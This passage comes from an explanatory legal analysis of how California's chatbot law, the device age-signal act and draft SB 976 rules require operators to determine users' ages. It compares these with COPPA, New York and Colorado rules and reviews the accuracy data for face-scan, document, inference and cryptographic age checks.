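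Knowing a user's age can help an app operator on this route, because a signal of 18 or over should count as the "actual knowledge" the operator needs to lift an adult's default limits. The Digital Age Assurance Act uses the same words, and it would be strange if the signal could prove a user's adulthood under one route and not the other.

The disadvantages come from other laws. A developer must use the signal to comply with "applicable law", so giving a 12-year-old the protections in Adam's Law may not be enough.

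### Under-13s and the federal privacy law

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to any other service once the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. The operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses that information. It must also let the parent review and delete the information, keep it secure, and retain it no longer than necessary.

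This law can cover nearly everything a child types into a chatbot. Its definition of personal information includes names, photographs, recordings of the child's voice, and facts about the child or her parents that the operator combines with an identifier, such as her account name. An operator that learns a user is 12 must in practice either obtain a parent's consent or stop collecting her information and delete what it holds.

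California can't decide what "actual knowledge" means in a federal statute, but it has little need to. An operator whose server has received an "under 13" signal knows, in the ordinary sense, that the user is under 13. Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger New Federal and State Children’s Privacy* (2025) draws the same connection between federal duties and the app store laws of several states, including California.

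Neither route under Adam's Law satisfies COPPA by itself. Switching off memory stops the chatbot from using earlier conversations, but the company still collects the current one. A parent who links an account to adjust time limits may not have received the notice or given the kind of consent that COPPA requires. The company could combine account linking with COPPA's notice and consent on one screen if the screen meets both laws' standards.

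The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has made age checks easier for companies. A facial scan or an identity document is itself personal information, so a service could break the law by collecting one from a 12-year-old before it knew her age. In a policy statement of February 2026, the FTC said it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect and use such information without a parent's consent solely to determine age. To qualify, services must delete the information promptly, protect it, and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. The policy doesn't excuse them from seeking a parent's consent after the check finds a child.

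Other parts of federal policy have become stricter. The FTC's amended COPPA rule, which has a general compliance date of April 2026, requires operators to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosure to train AI is not integral. A chatbot company would therefore need separate parental consent to share children's conversations with an outside model developer for training.

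### The browser gap

A chatbot may receive no age signal when someone opens its website without an account. The Act defines a signal as something an operating system sends "to an application", and a website is not an application. A browser such as Chrome is an application, so its developer receives the signal. But a developer is not allowed to share a signal with a third party for a purpose the Act doesn't require, which seems to prevent the browser from passing it to the chatbot.

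If someone signs up on the website and never installs the app, the company has no age signal to connect to the account. The company may therefore have obligations under COPPA when a 12-year-old uses the app on her phone, but not know her age when she uses a school laptop.

The Legislature tried to close this gap twice. AB 1043 covered websites when it first passed the Assembly privacy committee in 2025, but Wicks removed them because of technical and policy problems. AB 1856 then brought them back. Under amendments from April 2026, browsers would have requested the signal and relayed it to websites that another law required to verify ages. That might not have covered every chatbot site, since Adam's Law lets an operator protect all users as minors instead of checking ages.

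EFF objected that the plan would spread age data to many more companies before anyone had tested the original system. At a Senate committee hearing on 29 June, which CalMatters transcribed, opponents speaking for business groups argued that app stores have contracts with developers and can police how they handle the signal, but that the open web has no central gatekeeper. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the chair, agreed that the stores' existing relationships with developers made the system workable. The committee approved the bill 9 to 0, with amendments that kept an app's own linked website in the bill but removed other sites.

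The new text appeared on 1 July. Two weeks later, EFF told the Senate Appropriations Committee in a letter, *A.B. 1856* (Alajaji, 2026), that it was withdrawing its opposition because of the change, though it still objected to the underlying Act.

Padilla sat on that committee and moved to pass the bill. Wicks told its members that rules like those in their joint chatbot bill could work only "if we actually know the age of the user". Once AB 1856 no longer covered websites, the chatbot bill needed another way to deal with their visitors, which is probably why the final version of Adam's Law falls back on the social media law's standard.

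### The weakness of a typed age

Nobody has to check the age that an account holder enters, so a 15-year-old who enters a 1990 birth date when setting up a phone can obtain an adult signal. If she types the same date on a chatbot's website, the operator can't rely on it alone under the draft state rules. Under Adam's Law, the operator uses the device's signal first and applies the stricter standard only when it is unable to determine her age from that signal.

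The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1856 contains the same tension. The committee wrote that asking users for a birth date "provides no real verification" because a minor can easily lie. It then presented the device signal as a better path without explaining why a date typed into a phone is more reliable than one typed into a website. The California Assembly called the signal "tamper-resistant". The signal may be hard to alter between the operating system and the app, but a minor can still enter a false birth date on the phone.

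The best reason to trust a device's age signal over an app's own age question is that a parent usually enters the birth date while setting up the child's first phone. The parent has no immediate reason to lie, whereas a child who is asked their age on the way into an app does. Wicks called this the "upstream" way, with the age entered once in the family account and then fixed in the operating system. The entry also covers every app on the device, so a child can't escape it by opening a second account with the same service. Hatheway, in *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation*, identifies second accounts as a common weakness of checks run by individual platforms.

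This defense depends on the parent doing the setup. The Act's definition of an account holder assumes an adult, but the operating system doesn't have to confirm that an adult is setting up the phone. Parents can also enter a false age, perhaps to avoid restrictions on an unrelated app. The signal will probably work best for young children with new devices, and worst for teenagers who buy used phones or set up their own. It will therefore probably be less reliable for users like Adam Raine, who was 16 and whose case prompted the chatbot law.

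A false birth year entered on a device also affects more services than a lie to one website. Orrick, a law firm, notes that California's new social media restrictions for under-16s also start with the device signal and use another way of determining age only if the signal fails. One wrong birth year could therefore lead both chatbots and social media to treat a child as an adult.

Supporters can reply that accepting a weak check avoids the need to collect identity documents. In *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers the self-declared signal to verification because it keeps a user's identity separate from her age range. It still criticizes the mandate to build signals into every device, which it fears will sideline parents in decisions about their children's digital education. Typing in an age exposes less than sending a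 driver's license to each chatbot, but this advantage shrinks once a company must also check every user whose device sends no signal.

EFF argues that nobody should have to provide an age to use the internet, and that the Act will lead to age verification even though it doesn't require it. Operating system providers face penalties of up to $7,500 per child, so EFF expects them to protect themselves with identity checks and face scans.

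That prediction seems too strong for the Act alone. A provider that makes a good-faith effort isn't liable for a wrong signal, and the Act expressly doesn't require more personal information than its own procedure needs. Pressure to confirm ages is more likely to come from outside California. If Apple confirms ages for Texas, it may find it simpler to use the same checks everywhere.

EFF's concern about actual knowledge is harder to answer. Briefly's *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* reproduces EFF's warning that knowing a user is a minor could create liability under other laws and so encourage censorship. Adam's Law gives operators that incentive, because a company that turns away every user with a child's signal avoids most of its duties under the law. The Legislature refused the film studios' request to let developers tell app stores to block minors' downloads, reasoning that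 too many developers would use this option to avoid compliance. A chatbot operator can achieve much the same result by letting children download the app and then refusing to let them use it.

### One teenager, two devices

Ana is 15 and uses a companion app on her mother's tablet. Her mother set up the tablet in 2024. In June 2027, her mother finds the new settings screen and enters her own age, 44. The app requests a signal and receives "18 and over". If the app's operator determines ages, it gives Ana the adult product, with memory and no time limits.

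She is a missed minor, but the signal is correct because it describes the tablet's primary user. The Digital Age Assurance Act imposes no liability when somebody else uses a shared device, but this exemption covers only liability under that Act, and Adam's Law has no equivalent. The good-faith defense may not help either, since it concerns an *erroneous* signal. The operator would have to argue that it used the method section 21811 required and had no reason to doubt the result.

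An operator that protects everyone could do better here. Ana would get the crisis response and the limits on what the chatbot can say. But the adult signal would permit the operator to lift the default limits, and if it did so automatically, Ana would have memory and unlimited time again. The limits would stay on if the operator instead waited for her mother to ask for the change.

In August, Ana's mother buys her a phone and enters Ana's real birth date during setup. The phone sends the age signal "13 to 15", and Ana logs in to the account she used on the tablet. The operator then has two signals for one account, and the Act has no express rule for choosing between them. The operator could treat each device separately, which would fit the idea that a signal pertains to a device's primary user, but Ana could then use up her two hours on the phone and continue on the tablet.

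The safer course is to treat the shared account as a child's on both devices and offer the mother her own account. Once she links it to Ana's, she can adjust the limits or, because Ana is under 16, switch off access. When Ana turns 16, the phone's signal will change, but the app will receive the new signal only when it next requests one.

If Ana had bought a used phone and set it up herself as a 37-year-old, the app would have received a second adult signal. The operator would have had to treat that as the primary indicator of her age until it had clear and convincing information that the signal was wrong.

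## Determining age when there is no signal

An operator that chooses to determine users' ages gets no age signal from many older phones or from people who have only used its chatbot in a browser. For these users, Adam's Law borrows a standard from the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976, passed in 2024). From 1 January 2027, that act bars social media companies from showing someone an "addictive feed", roughly a stream of other people's posts chosen with data about the viewer, unless the company has a parent's verified consent or has reasonably determined that the viewer is not a minor. The same conditions apply to notifications at night and during school hours.

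"Reasonably determined" is vague, so the act requires the Attorney General to clarify it by regulation. His department, the California Department of Justice, published proposed rules in May 2026, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains each provision.

### What Adam's Law borrows

Under Section 21811, an operator without a signal must "rely on the age determination with respect to the user" made under the social media standard. Read literally, this works only if someone has already made a determination. Meta may have done so, since it runs both social networks and a chatbot. But a company that offers only a companion app has no social media feed and so no determination to rely on. The sensible reading is that such a company must make one itself by the same standard, since the fallback would otherwise be useless to many of the companies that need it.

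It is harder to tell how many of the draft rules apply along with the standard. Sections 561 to 563 describe what makes a determination reasonable, so they clearly matter. The sections on appeals, circumvention and later reports impose further duties on social media companies, and a chatbot company could argue that Adam's Law adopted the definition without those duties. But the borrowed subparagraph refers to determinations made "pursuant to regulations", which could mean the whole procedure. A company that followed only the definition would take a legal risk to save fairly little work.

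Only the Attorney General can sue over SB 976, under *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 27006*. Adam's Law also lets local prosecutors, such as district attorneys, sue over section 21811, so one of them could litigate what "reasonably determined" means.

Adam's Law does not borrow SB 976's alternative of parental consent, so a parent can't consent to the full adult product for a child.

### Accepted methods and the public report

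Under section 560 of the draft, a company starts with what it actually knows about a user's age. An adult age signal is enough by itself to treat the user as an adult unless, as in the Digital Age Assurance Act, there is clear and convincing information to the contrary.

The Attorney General expected most businesses to learn ages from the signal. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) described a signal that developers receive when a user downloads an app or enters a website. The legislature dropped most websites from the signal system that summer, so more companies will probably need the fallback than the Attorney General assumed.

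Section 561 requires a company without such knowledge to use at least one "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" method of age assurance. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists the five examples in the draft:

- biological or behavioral signals, such as a face or a pattern of use;
- verified information other than age;
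- cryptographic techniques, which can prove that someone is an adult without revealing anything else;
- government-issued identification;
- any method that satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance systems.

A company may use a method outside this list, but the method must be reasonably effective at identifying users under 18, measurably consistent, and testable, with results that give its accuracy as a number. The company must also apply the method competently, because the Attorney General treats a sound method applied carelessly as a failure.

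The company must publish a report on its website that covers its methods, the data they use, why it relies on that data, and how often it tests and audits the methods. The report must include a figure for how well each method identifies minors as minors. The Attorney General's description of the report includes no matching figure for adults, which makes the published number easy to misread. If one company's method caught 950 of 1,000 minors and misjudged 20 of 1,000 adults, while another's caught 960 minors and misjudged 300 adults, the second company would publish the better score, and a method that classed everyone as a minor would score 100%.

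Commenters disagreed about how much companies should disclose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected that detailed reports would give attackers a "roadmap" and proposed that companies keep the details on file for the Attorney General (*Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit that supports SB 976, recommended that the report also cover how the company stores the data, how long it keeps the data, and which outside firms receive it. It also recommended that companies link to the report whenever they ask for a user's age (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026).

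CCIA's worry is reasonable for defenses against fake images, although a company can summarize those without explaining how to get around them. CCIA has much less reason to worry about accuracy figures. A chatbot company may also have to disclose less detail, because Adam's Law requires only a "high-level description" of its age checks.

### Identity documents

Section 562 forbids companies from making government identification the only way to prove age. Some adults have no identification, and others don't want to send it to an online platform. A driver's license also reveals more than age, such as a home address. Several commenters had told the Attorney General that an identification requirement would have a discriminatory effect.

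The draft requires only one alternative to identification, so a company could offer a license upload and a face scan, and an adult who objected to both could not get the full product. EPIC recommended at least two alternatives, one of them cryptographic. That would help an adult who refuses a face scan, but it would also require a small chatbot company to find a supplier of a less familiar technology.

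### What does not count as a reasonable determination

Section 563 lists grounds on which a company may not treat someone as an adult. The list is not exhaustive, so a method that relies on none of these grounds can still be unreasonable.

| Ground for treating the user as an adult | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| The user's own statement that she is an adult | Never enough |
| Terms of service that exclude minors | Never enough |
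| An online payment method that minors can also use | Never enough |
| A face scan or other biometric check | Not enough without measures against photos, recorded video and altered images |
| A method with known risks from poor or incomplete documents, images or data | Not enough without measures to reduce the risk |
| A method with known differences in error rates between demographic groups | Not enough without measures to reduce the differences |
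| A method with other substantial known risks | Not enough without measures to reduce them |
| Any method, if the result is unreasonable given everything the company knows about the user | Not enough |
| An inconclusive check | Never enough |

The rule on payments affects companion apps that sell subscriptions. A user who has paid for a year with a prepaid card has not proved her age, since a 15-year-old can buy the same card.

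A company can't rely on a user's own statement that she is 30, but EPIC read the draft as letting it rely on a user's statement that she is 15. This difference makes sense because people rarely have a reason to pretend to be younger to get a more limited product.

The requirement to consider everything the company knows could matter more for chatbots than for social media, because a video platform has a record of what a user watches, while a chatbot company may hold months of conversation about homework, parents and friends. If the chatbot's memory contains a note that the user is in tenth grade, a face scan that estimates her age as 19 would hardly justify treating her as an adult. It is less clear whether a company "knows" something that appears only in transcripts nobody has analyzed.

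This test is also stricter than the one for age signals. When a browser user passes a face scan, evidence too weak to override a signal could still make the result unreasonable. A 15-year-old who drops the same hints about school on both devices is therefore more likely to get the child protections on a laptop than on a phone that somebody set up with a false birth date.

CCIA asked the Attorney General to delete this provision, arguing that companies often keep different kinds of user data separate to protect privacy and that the rule would push them to combine it. The statement of reasons leaves this objection largely unanswered. It instead addresses the concern that a single unreliable clue might bind a company, stating that no one piece of information is decisive and that only what the company knows at the time of the check counts.

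Two other commenters wanted companies to use existing information in an adult's favor as well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California SB 976 Comment Letter* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies data practices, noted that inferences could help confirm an age as well as cast doubt on it. EPIC proposed treating the holder of any account more than ten years old as a known adult. This would rarely be wrong, because only someone who opened the account before turning eight could still be a minor. But it would do little for chatbot companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so no account opened for it could qualify before late 2032.

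### Inconclusive checks and appeals

An age check can be inconclusive. The software may be unable to estimate an age from a dark selfie, or its estimate may be a range from 16 to 21. Under section 563, the company must not treat that user as an adult. SB 976 requires a positive finding that the user is not a minor, and an inconclusive check does not provide one.

Under Adam's Law, a 34-year-old whose browser check is inconclusive would probably get the child protections, with default limits that only a linked parent could change. She could get the ordinary product only by proving her age some other way.

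Section 564 of the draft requires a company to let users appeal both a finding that they are minors and a failure to reach any finding. The company must accept additional information, evaluate all of it, decide in good faith whether it justifies a different result, and explain its decision in writing.

The draft apparently sets no deadline for that decision. EPIC asked for a time limit, warning that companies might understaff the process and leave users waiting. It also asked the Attorney General to make clear that identification can't be the only means of appeal. Both changes would improve the rule, since an adult who chose a face scan to avoid sending her license gains little from an appeal that requires it.

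### Hidden locations, other devices and later reports

Section 565 requires reasonable measures against circumvention, fraud and misuse, and a documented procedure that accounts for new techniques. A company that scans faces must confirm that a live person is in front of the camera.

The company must also consider how users might hide that they are in California. A 15-year-old in Fresno could appear to be in Nevada by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes her traffic through another place. If the company already collects location data for marketing or personalized content, it can't ignore that data when deciding whether a user is in California. CCIA feared that companies would start tracking users' locations as a precaution, and asked the Attorney General to accept any reliable industry-standard measure. The explanation of section 565 refers to location data collected for other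 purposes, which suggests that a company need not collect more, but saying so in the rule would remove the doubt.

The cross-reference to SB 976 also creates a small problem with location, because SB 976 defines a minor as a user under 18 who is located in California. A company could conclude that a 15-year-old is "not a minor" because she seems to be in Reno, without learning anything about her age. An operator shouldn't treat her as an adult under Adam's Law on that basis, because Adam's Law defines a child by age alone.

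Under section 566, a company that knows or reasonably determines that someone is a minor must apply that finding on its website, in its app and everywhere else the person uses the service. CCIA wanted to limit this to people who use the same account. EPIC wanted to extend it to findings of adulthood, so that a woman who proved her age on her phone wouldn't have to do it again on her laptop.

The rule has a gap for inconclusive checks, because an inconclusive check does not establish that the user is a minor. A teenager whose browser check is inconclusive could open the app on a parent's tablet, which sends an adult signal. Section 566 would not require the company to carry the inconclusive result over to the tablet, though the company would still have to consider any clear evidence of her age.

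Under Section 567, a company that receives a report or other information indicating that a user is a minor must investigate and decide in good faith whether to change its earlier finding. If it changes the finding, it must notify the user in writing and give the reason, and the user can then appeal.

CCIA argued that people could file false reports to silence other users, and proposed limiting the duty to reports from parents and guardians who submit evidence of their right to supervise the account. That danger is real on a social network, where users argue in public, but smaller on a companion chatbot, where few strangers know that an account exists. CCIA's limit would also let a company disregard reports from a teacher or an older sister. From July 2027, Adam's Law will separately require operators that admit children to let third parties report child safety risks, so one reporting page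 could serve both purposes.

### Accuracy figures in New York and none in California

The draft doesn't specify how many minors a method may miss. The Attorney General considered setting minimum accuracy figures and acknowledged that they could make the standard clearer, but he rejected them. He wanted to let companies choose methods that suit their circumstances, and he expected the technology to improve so quickly that a figure set now might soon fall below industry practice. He also relied on the public reports to show whether a company's determinations are reasonable.

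This reasoning is only partly convincing. A minimum doesn't stop companies from doing better, and the state can raise it later. Without one, a company that misses 8% of 16-year-olds can't tell whether its method is lawful, and a prosecutor can't easily prove that it isn't.

New York, by contrast, sets numerical limits, though it doesn't prescribe a technology either, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The limits are in final rules that the state's Attorney General issued on 28 July 2026 under the SAFE for Kids Act, a similar law on social media feeds. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reports that they include maximum rates of mistaking minors for adults, which vary by age group, and a 98 percent figure for detecting circumvention. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act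 Rules* (2026) describes the certification and record-keeping requirements, and PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act* covers the treatment of inconclusive checks.

| | California's draft | New York's final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Reasonably effective", with no minimum | Numerical minimums |
| Proof of accuracy | The company's own testing and public report | Annual certification of each method |
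| Government identification | Never the only method of checking age | Never the only method, for checks or appeals |
| Inconclusive check | No finding of adulthood | Company may presume adulthood on set conditions |
| Records | Deletion of age-check data as soon as the company no longer needs it to comply | Test results for ten years, records of users' checks for five |
| Start | Not final as of 24 November 2026 | 25 January 2027 |

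New York's figures may become an informal benchmark in California. The California draft lets a company's report name other states' frameworks that its method satisfies, and a New York certificate would be useful evidence that the method is reasonably effective. The company would still need different software settings for inconclusive checks, because New York lets it presume that a user is an adult in cases where California would treat the user's age as unproven.

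Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). Draft rules in the department's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define age categories of under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 24, and over 25. Read literally, these categories leave out people who are exactly 25. The department scheduled a public hearing for 26 October.

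### Children of unknown age

Colorado's three categories for minors would suit Adam's Law better than California's own fallback, the social media standard. Adam's Law has different rules for children under 16 and those aged 16 and 17 on stored conversations and parents' control of access. The social media standard can't distinguish between these groups because SB 976 treats everyone under 18 alike.

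Suppose a browser user named Theo fails his age check. If the operator guesses that he is 16 and stores his conversations, but he is really 14, it has violated the default limit on memory. If it guesses that he is 14 but he is really 17, it has only withheld a feature it was free to withhold. The safe policy is therefore to apply the stricter provision in each case, by storing no conversations and letting a linked parent switch off access. Adam's Law does not forbid offering that control to the parent of a 17-year-old.

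The operator could also ask Theo his age. The draft forbids relying on a user's claim to be an adult, but the Attorney General's explanation doesn't address a minor's claim to be 16, and Adam's Law sets no standard for such a claim. Asking also has a drawback, because the federal rules on parental consent apply if Theo answers that he is 12.

Some checks give the operator an approximate age anyway. A face scan might put Theo at about 14, which would be enough to choose between the provisions. But the draft lets companies use data from an age check only to comply with the social media rules. CCIA and the Future of Privacy Forum both pointed out that SB 976 also allows companies to use the data to comply with "another applicable law". Adam's Law is such a law. If the Attorney General kept the narrower wording, a company might have to check the same person twice, once for its social feed and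 again for its chatbot. That would defeat the purpose of telling operators to rely on the social media determination, so a court would probably prefer the statute's wording. The Attorney General could avoid the dispute by copying that wording into the final rules.

### If the rules are late

SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and he seems likely to miss that date. On 24 November, the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) reported that staff were still reviewing public comments. Once the department submits the rules, the Office of Administrative Law, which checks state regulations for procedural and legal defects, has 30 working days to review them. Even if the department had submitted them that day, the full review period would have run into January. Substantive changes to the rules would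 add at least 15 days for public comment.

California regulations also normally take effect on quarterly dates, so rules filed with the Secretary of State between December and February would start on 1 April 2027, unless the Attorney General showed good cause for an earlier date.

The duty to determine age applies even before regulations are issued. SB 976 requires a reasonable determination "including pursuant to regulations", and "including" implies that a determination can be reasonable or unreasonable without them. CCIA urged the Attorney General to keep applying the actual-knowledge standard after 2026, but he can't preserve by regulation a standard that the statute replaces on 1 January 2027.

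Until the rules are final, an operator would have to defend its method under the ordinary meaning of "reasonable". The draft would not bind a court, but the studies behind it would be useful evidence, especially against a company that relied on birth dates typed in by users. An operator that follows the draft now is unlikely to waste much effort, because it can adjust the parts most likely to change without replacing its age check. Those are the parts that commenters contested, such as the data limits and the content of the public report.

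Other legislation from 2026 seems to have left the borrowed standard unchanged. The law most likely to change it was AB 1709, which sets age restrictions for social media and which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. According to its title in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), that law adds chapters to two other codes and does not amend section 27001 of the Health and Safety Code, which contains the standard. Adam's Law doesn't amend that section either. Operators should still check it for later amendments, because Adam's Law refers to a single lettered subparagraph, and even renumbering could make that reference point to the wrong text.

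## Choosing an age check and measuring its errors

An operator with no age signal for a user can choose from five main kinds of check: a face scan, an identity document, inference from what the user does and writes, a cryptographic credential, or a search of existing records. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, concluded that no existing method is both accurate enough and widely enough available to work alone. Most operators will therefore need at least two, and how they combine them affects how many minors they miss and how many adults they mistake for minors.

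### Estimating age from a face

A face scan usually takes less than a minute. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on tests funded by the Australian government, describes four steps:

1. *Capture.* The user takes a selfie or a short video.
2. *Analysis.* A model trained on photographs of people with known ages processes features such as skin texture and bone structure.
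3. *Result.* The service receives an estimated age, or only a yes or no to a question such as whether the user is over 18.
4. *Deletion.* The company deletes the image once it has the result.

A liveness check runs during the first step. It tests whether a person, rather than a photograph or a screen, is in front of the camera, for example by asking the user to change her expression. A system can be good at this and poor at estimating age, or the reverse.

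Because the estimate is uncertain, services commonly set a *cut-off* above the legal age. With a cut-off of 25, a user estimated to be 26 gets the adult product, while a user estimated to be 23 has to prove her age another way.

### Matching a document to a selfie

For a document check, the user photographs a driver's license or passport and then takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the two faces. The comparison is facial recognition, which establishes whether two photographs are of the same person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from age estimation, which needs only one photograph and doesn't involve the person's identity.

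For an honest user with a genuine document, this check has no uncertainty near 18, so a girl who turns 18 tomorrow fails today and passes tomorrow. Errors arise when the document is fake or belongs to someone else, and Rescorla and colleagues consider such attacks hard to detect remotely. The selfie comparison should stop a boy from using his father's license, but it is less likely to stop him from using the license of an older brother who looks like him.

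Document checks also shut out the many adults who have no identification, which is one reason California's draft rules require an alternative.

### Inferring age from behavior and conversation

To infer a user's age, an operator might have a model estimate the probability that she is a minor, based on the age of her account, her stated age and her long-term patterns of use. Several large platforms and chatbot companies already do this.

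Conversation text offers more direct clues. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, contains an example of how to weigh them. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written a given Reddit post. The model was to answer yes if it found one of the following:

- a direct statement of age;
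- one very strong clue about teenage life and one moderate clue;
- at least three moderate clues, such as homework, classmates or prom.

Slang and an emotional tone were not enough. The researchers used the results only to screen posts, not as verified ages.

A chatbot operator with similar rules would probably flag a user who mentions homework, a curfew and prom tickets. It could easily overlook a lonely 16-year-old who talks only about music and not being able to sleep. Text is therefore better for identifying minors than for confirming that someone is an adult, since a user who never mentions school may still be a minor.

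New users are also a problem because they have no history, so Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioral inference a possible backup but less suitable as the main check. They found little independent research on its accuracy.

Methods for detecting minors from text are improving. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that controls when a language model may judge a speaker's age and makes it cite evidence from the dialogue. They tested it on 8,328 Chinese dialogues constructed under controlled conditions. Its F1 score for minors was 6.37 percentage points higher than the score from simply asking a model from the same family. F1 combines the share of minors a system finds with the share of people it flags who really are minors. The gain is useful, but a California operator can't use it to estimate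 how many of its own minor users the system would miss.

The results for speech are worse. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three language models that accept audio. The models classified the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18, and every model sometimes gave both an under-13 and an over-18 answer for the same recording.

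During the study, a provider also replaced one of the models with a successor that refused almost all questions about age. An operator whose age check relied on that model would have lost the check without changing anything itself. Stewart and colleagues conclude that claims about age checks need testing on the whole system, including how it handles refusals and contradictory answers.

### Proving only "over 18"

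A cryptographic credential lets someone prove that she is an adult without revealing her name or birth date. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a motor vehicle department, confirms her identity and places a signed digital ID on her phone.
2. The phone stores the ID's secret key in a protected chip, which makes the ID hard to copy.
3. When the chatbot service asks whether she is over 18, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that demonstrates that it holds a valid ID with an eligible birth date and discloses nothing else.
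4. The service verifies the proof and records that the user is an adult.

The birth date behind the proof is as accurate as the one on a physical license. But the proof shows only that the phone holds an adult's credential, so an adult could add her ID to a teenager's phone or briefly lend him her own phone. The strong privacy also makes misuse harder to notice, because a service can't tell whether a hundred accounts have used the same credential. Methods for limiting reuse exist, but Rescorla and colleagues describe them as new and untested.

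Few people can use such credentials yet. Google has deployed a version on Android at a limited scale, and most jurisdictions don't offer a digital ID that works for age checks. A California operator could accept these credentials in 2027 but would need another method for most users.

### Searching email, phone and payment records

A user can also supply an email address, phone number or payment card, which a checking company compares with existing records. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, the company generally finds facts in trusted sources, links them to the user, infers a likely age range, and reports whether they are above the threshold. For example, an email address that appears on a mortgage application from ten years ago almost certainly belongs to an adult.

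The main weakness of checking records is that the record may not belong to the person using the chatbot. A 15-year-old on a family phone plan may have a number registered to her mother, and she can type in her father's card details. The draft rules exclude payment methods that minors can also use, but even a true credit card, which a bank issues to an adult, shows only that the user knows an adult's card number.

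### How accurate face scans are near 18

Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimation software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and US immigration offices. NIST keeps adding results to their report, and the August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

The lowest average error by any algorithm on the same set of Mexican visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 years in the 2025 update. But the average doesn't show how often software greatly overestimates a minor's age, which is the error that matters most here.

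The table below gives the share of people in immigration office photographs whose estimated age was 25 or more. It compares algorithms from the companies Idemia, Ondato and Hangzhuo AIlu, which had the lowest, middle and highest rates for 17-year-olds, respectively.

| True age | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
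| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 16.9% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

The share of 17-year-olds who pass therefore depends heavily on the choice of supplier. With the same cut-off, one algorithm would pass one in 50 and another would pass half. The last three rows also show the effect on young adults. The middle algorithm would clear only 10.7% of 18-year-olds and send the rest to a second check.

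These photographs have even lighting and plain backgrounds, and the people in them aren't wearing glasses. Most algorithms did worse on border photographs taken with a webcam. But modern phones can take better pictures than the ones NIST used. Rescorla and colleagues report that one company's average error for 18-year-olds was 1.1 years on high-quality phone images, compared with 2.6 years in NIST's test.

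Even an error of about one year misclassifies many people close to the cut-off age. When the Australian trial tested the same company's system with a cut-off of 18, the system passed 25% of 17-year-olds and rejected more than half of 18-year-olds.

The figures also go out of date quickly, because NIST lets each developer submit new software every four months. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest overall rate of minors passing at a cut-off of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, plus or minus one percentage point. The 2025 report has some lower overall rates, but these depend heavily on how many 14-year-olds and 17-year-olds are in the sample. An operator comparing suppliers should therefore ask for results at each age.

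### The Australian results for younger teenagers

The Australian trial put 13 suppliers' systems through more than 27,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. Its detailed results are for the age limits of 13 and 16. Both limits matter in California because an operator that learns a child is under 13 has federal duties, and Adam's Law treats children under 16 differently from older teenagers.

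Six suppliers' systems wrongly classified 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13 as at least 16. They also rejected 14% of 16-year-olds. The Age Check Certification Scheme left two other suppliers out of these figures for consistently poor performance, and including them would make the error rates higher.

With the age limit set at 13, seven systems passed 63% of 12-year-olds and rejected 24% of 13-year-olds. A face scan that estimates a user's age at about 16 is therefore a weak reason to give her the settings for 16-year-olds.

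The Australian report states that the number of minors passing an adults-only check approaches zero once the check requires an estimated age of 21 or 22. That looks optimistic given NIST's results, in which the median algorithm estimated 7.8% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older. The two tests used different photographs and a different mix of suppliers, which may explain part of the gap. NIST's results are the better basis for choosing a cut-off because its sample is much larger and its figures for each age are public.

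The trial also can't serve as a certificate of legal compliance. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* states that it did not assess whether products comply with Australian law or international standards. It did not assess compliance with California law either.

### Differences between demographic groups

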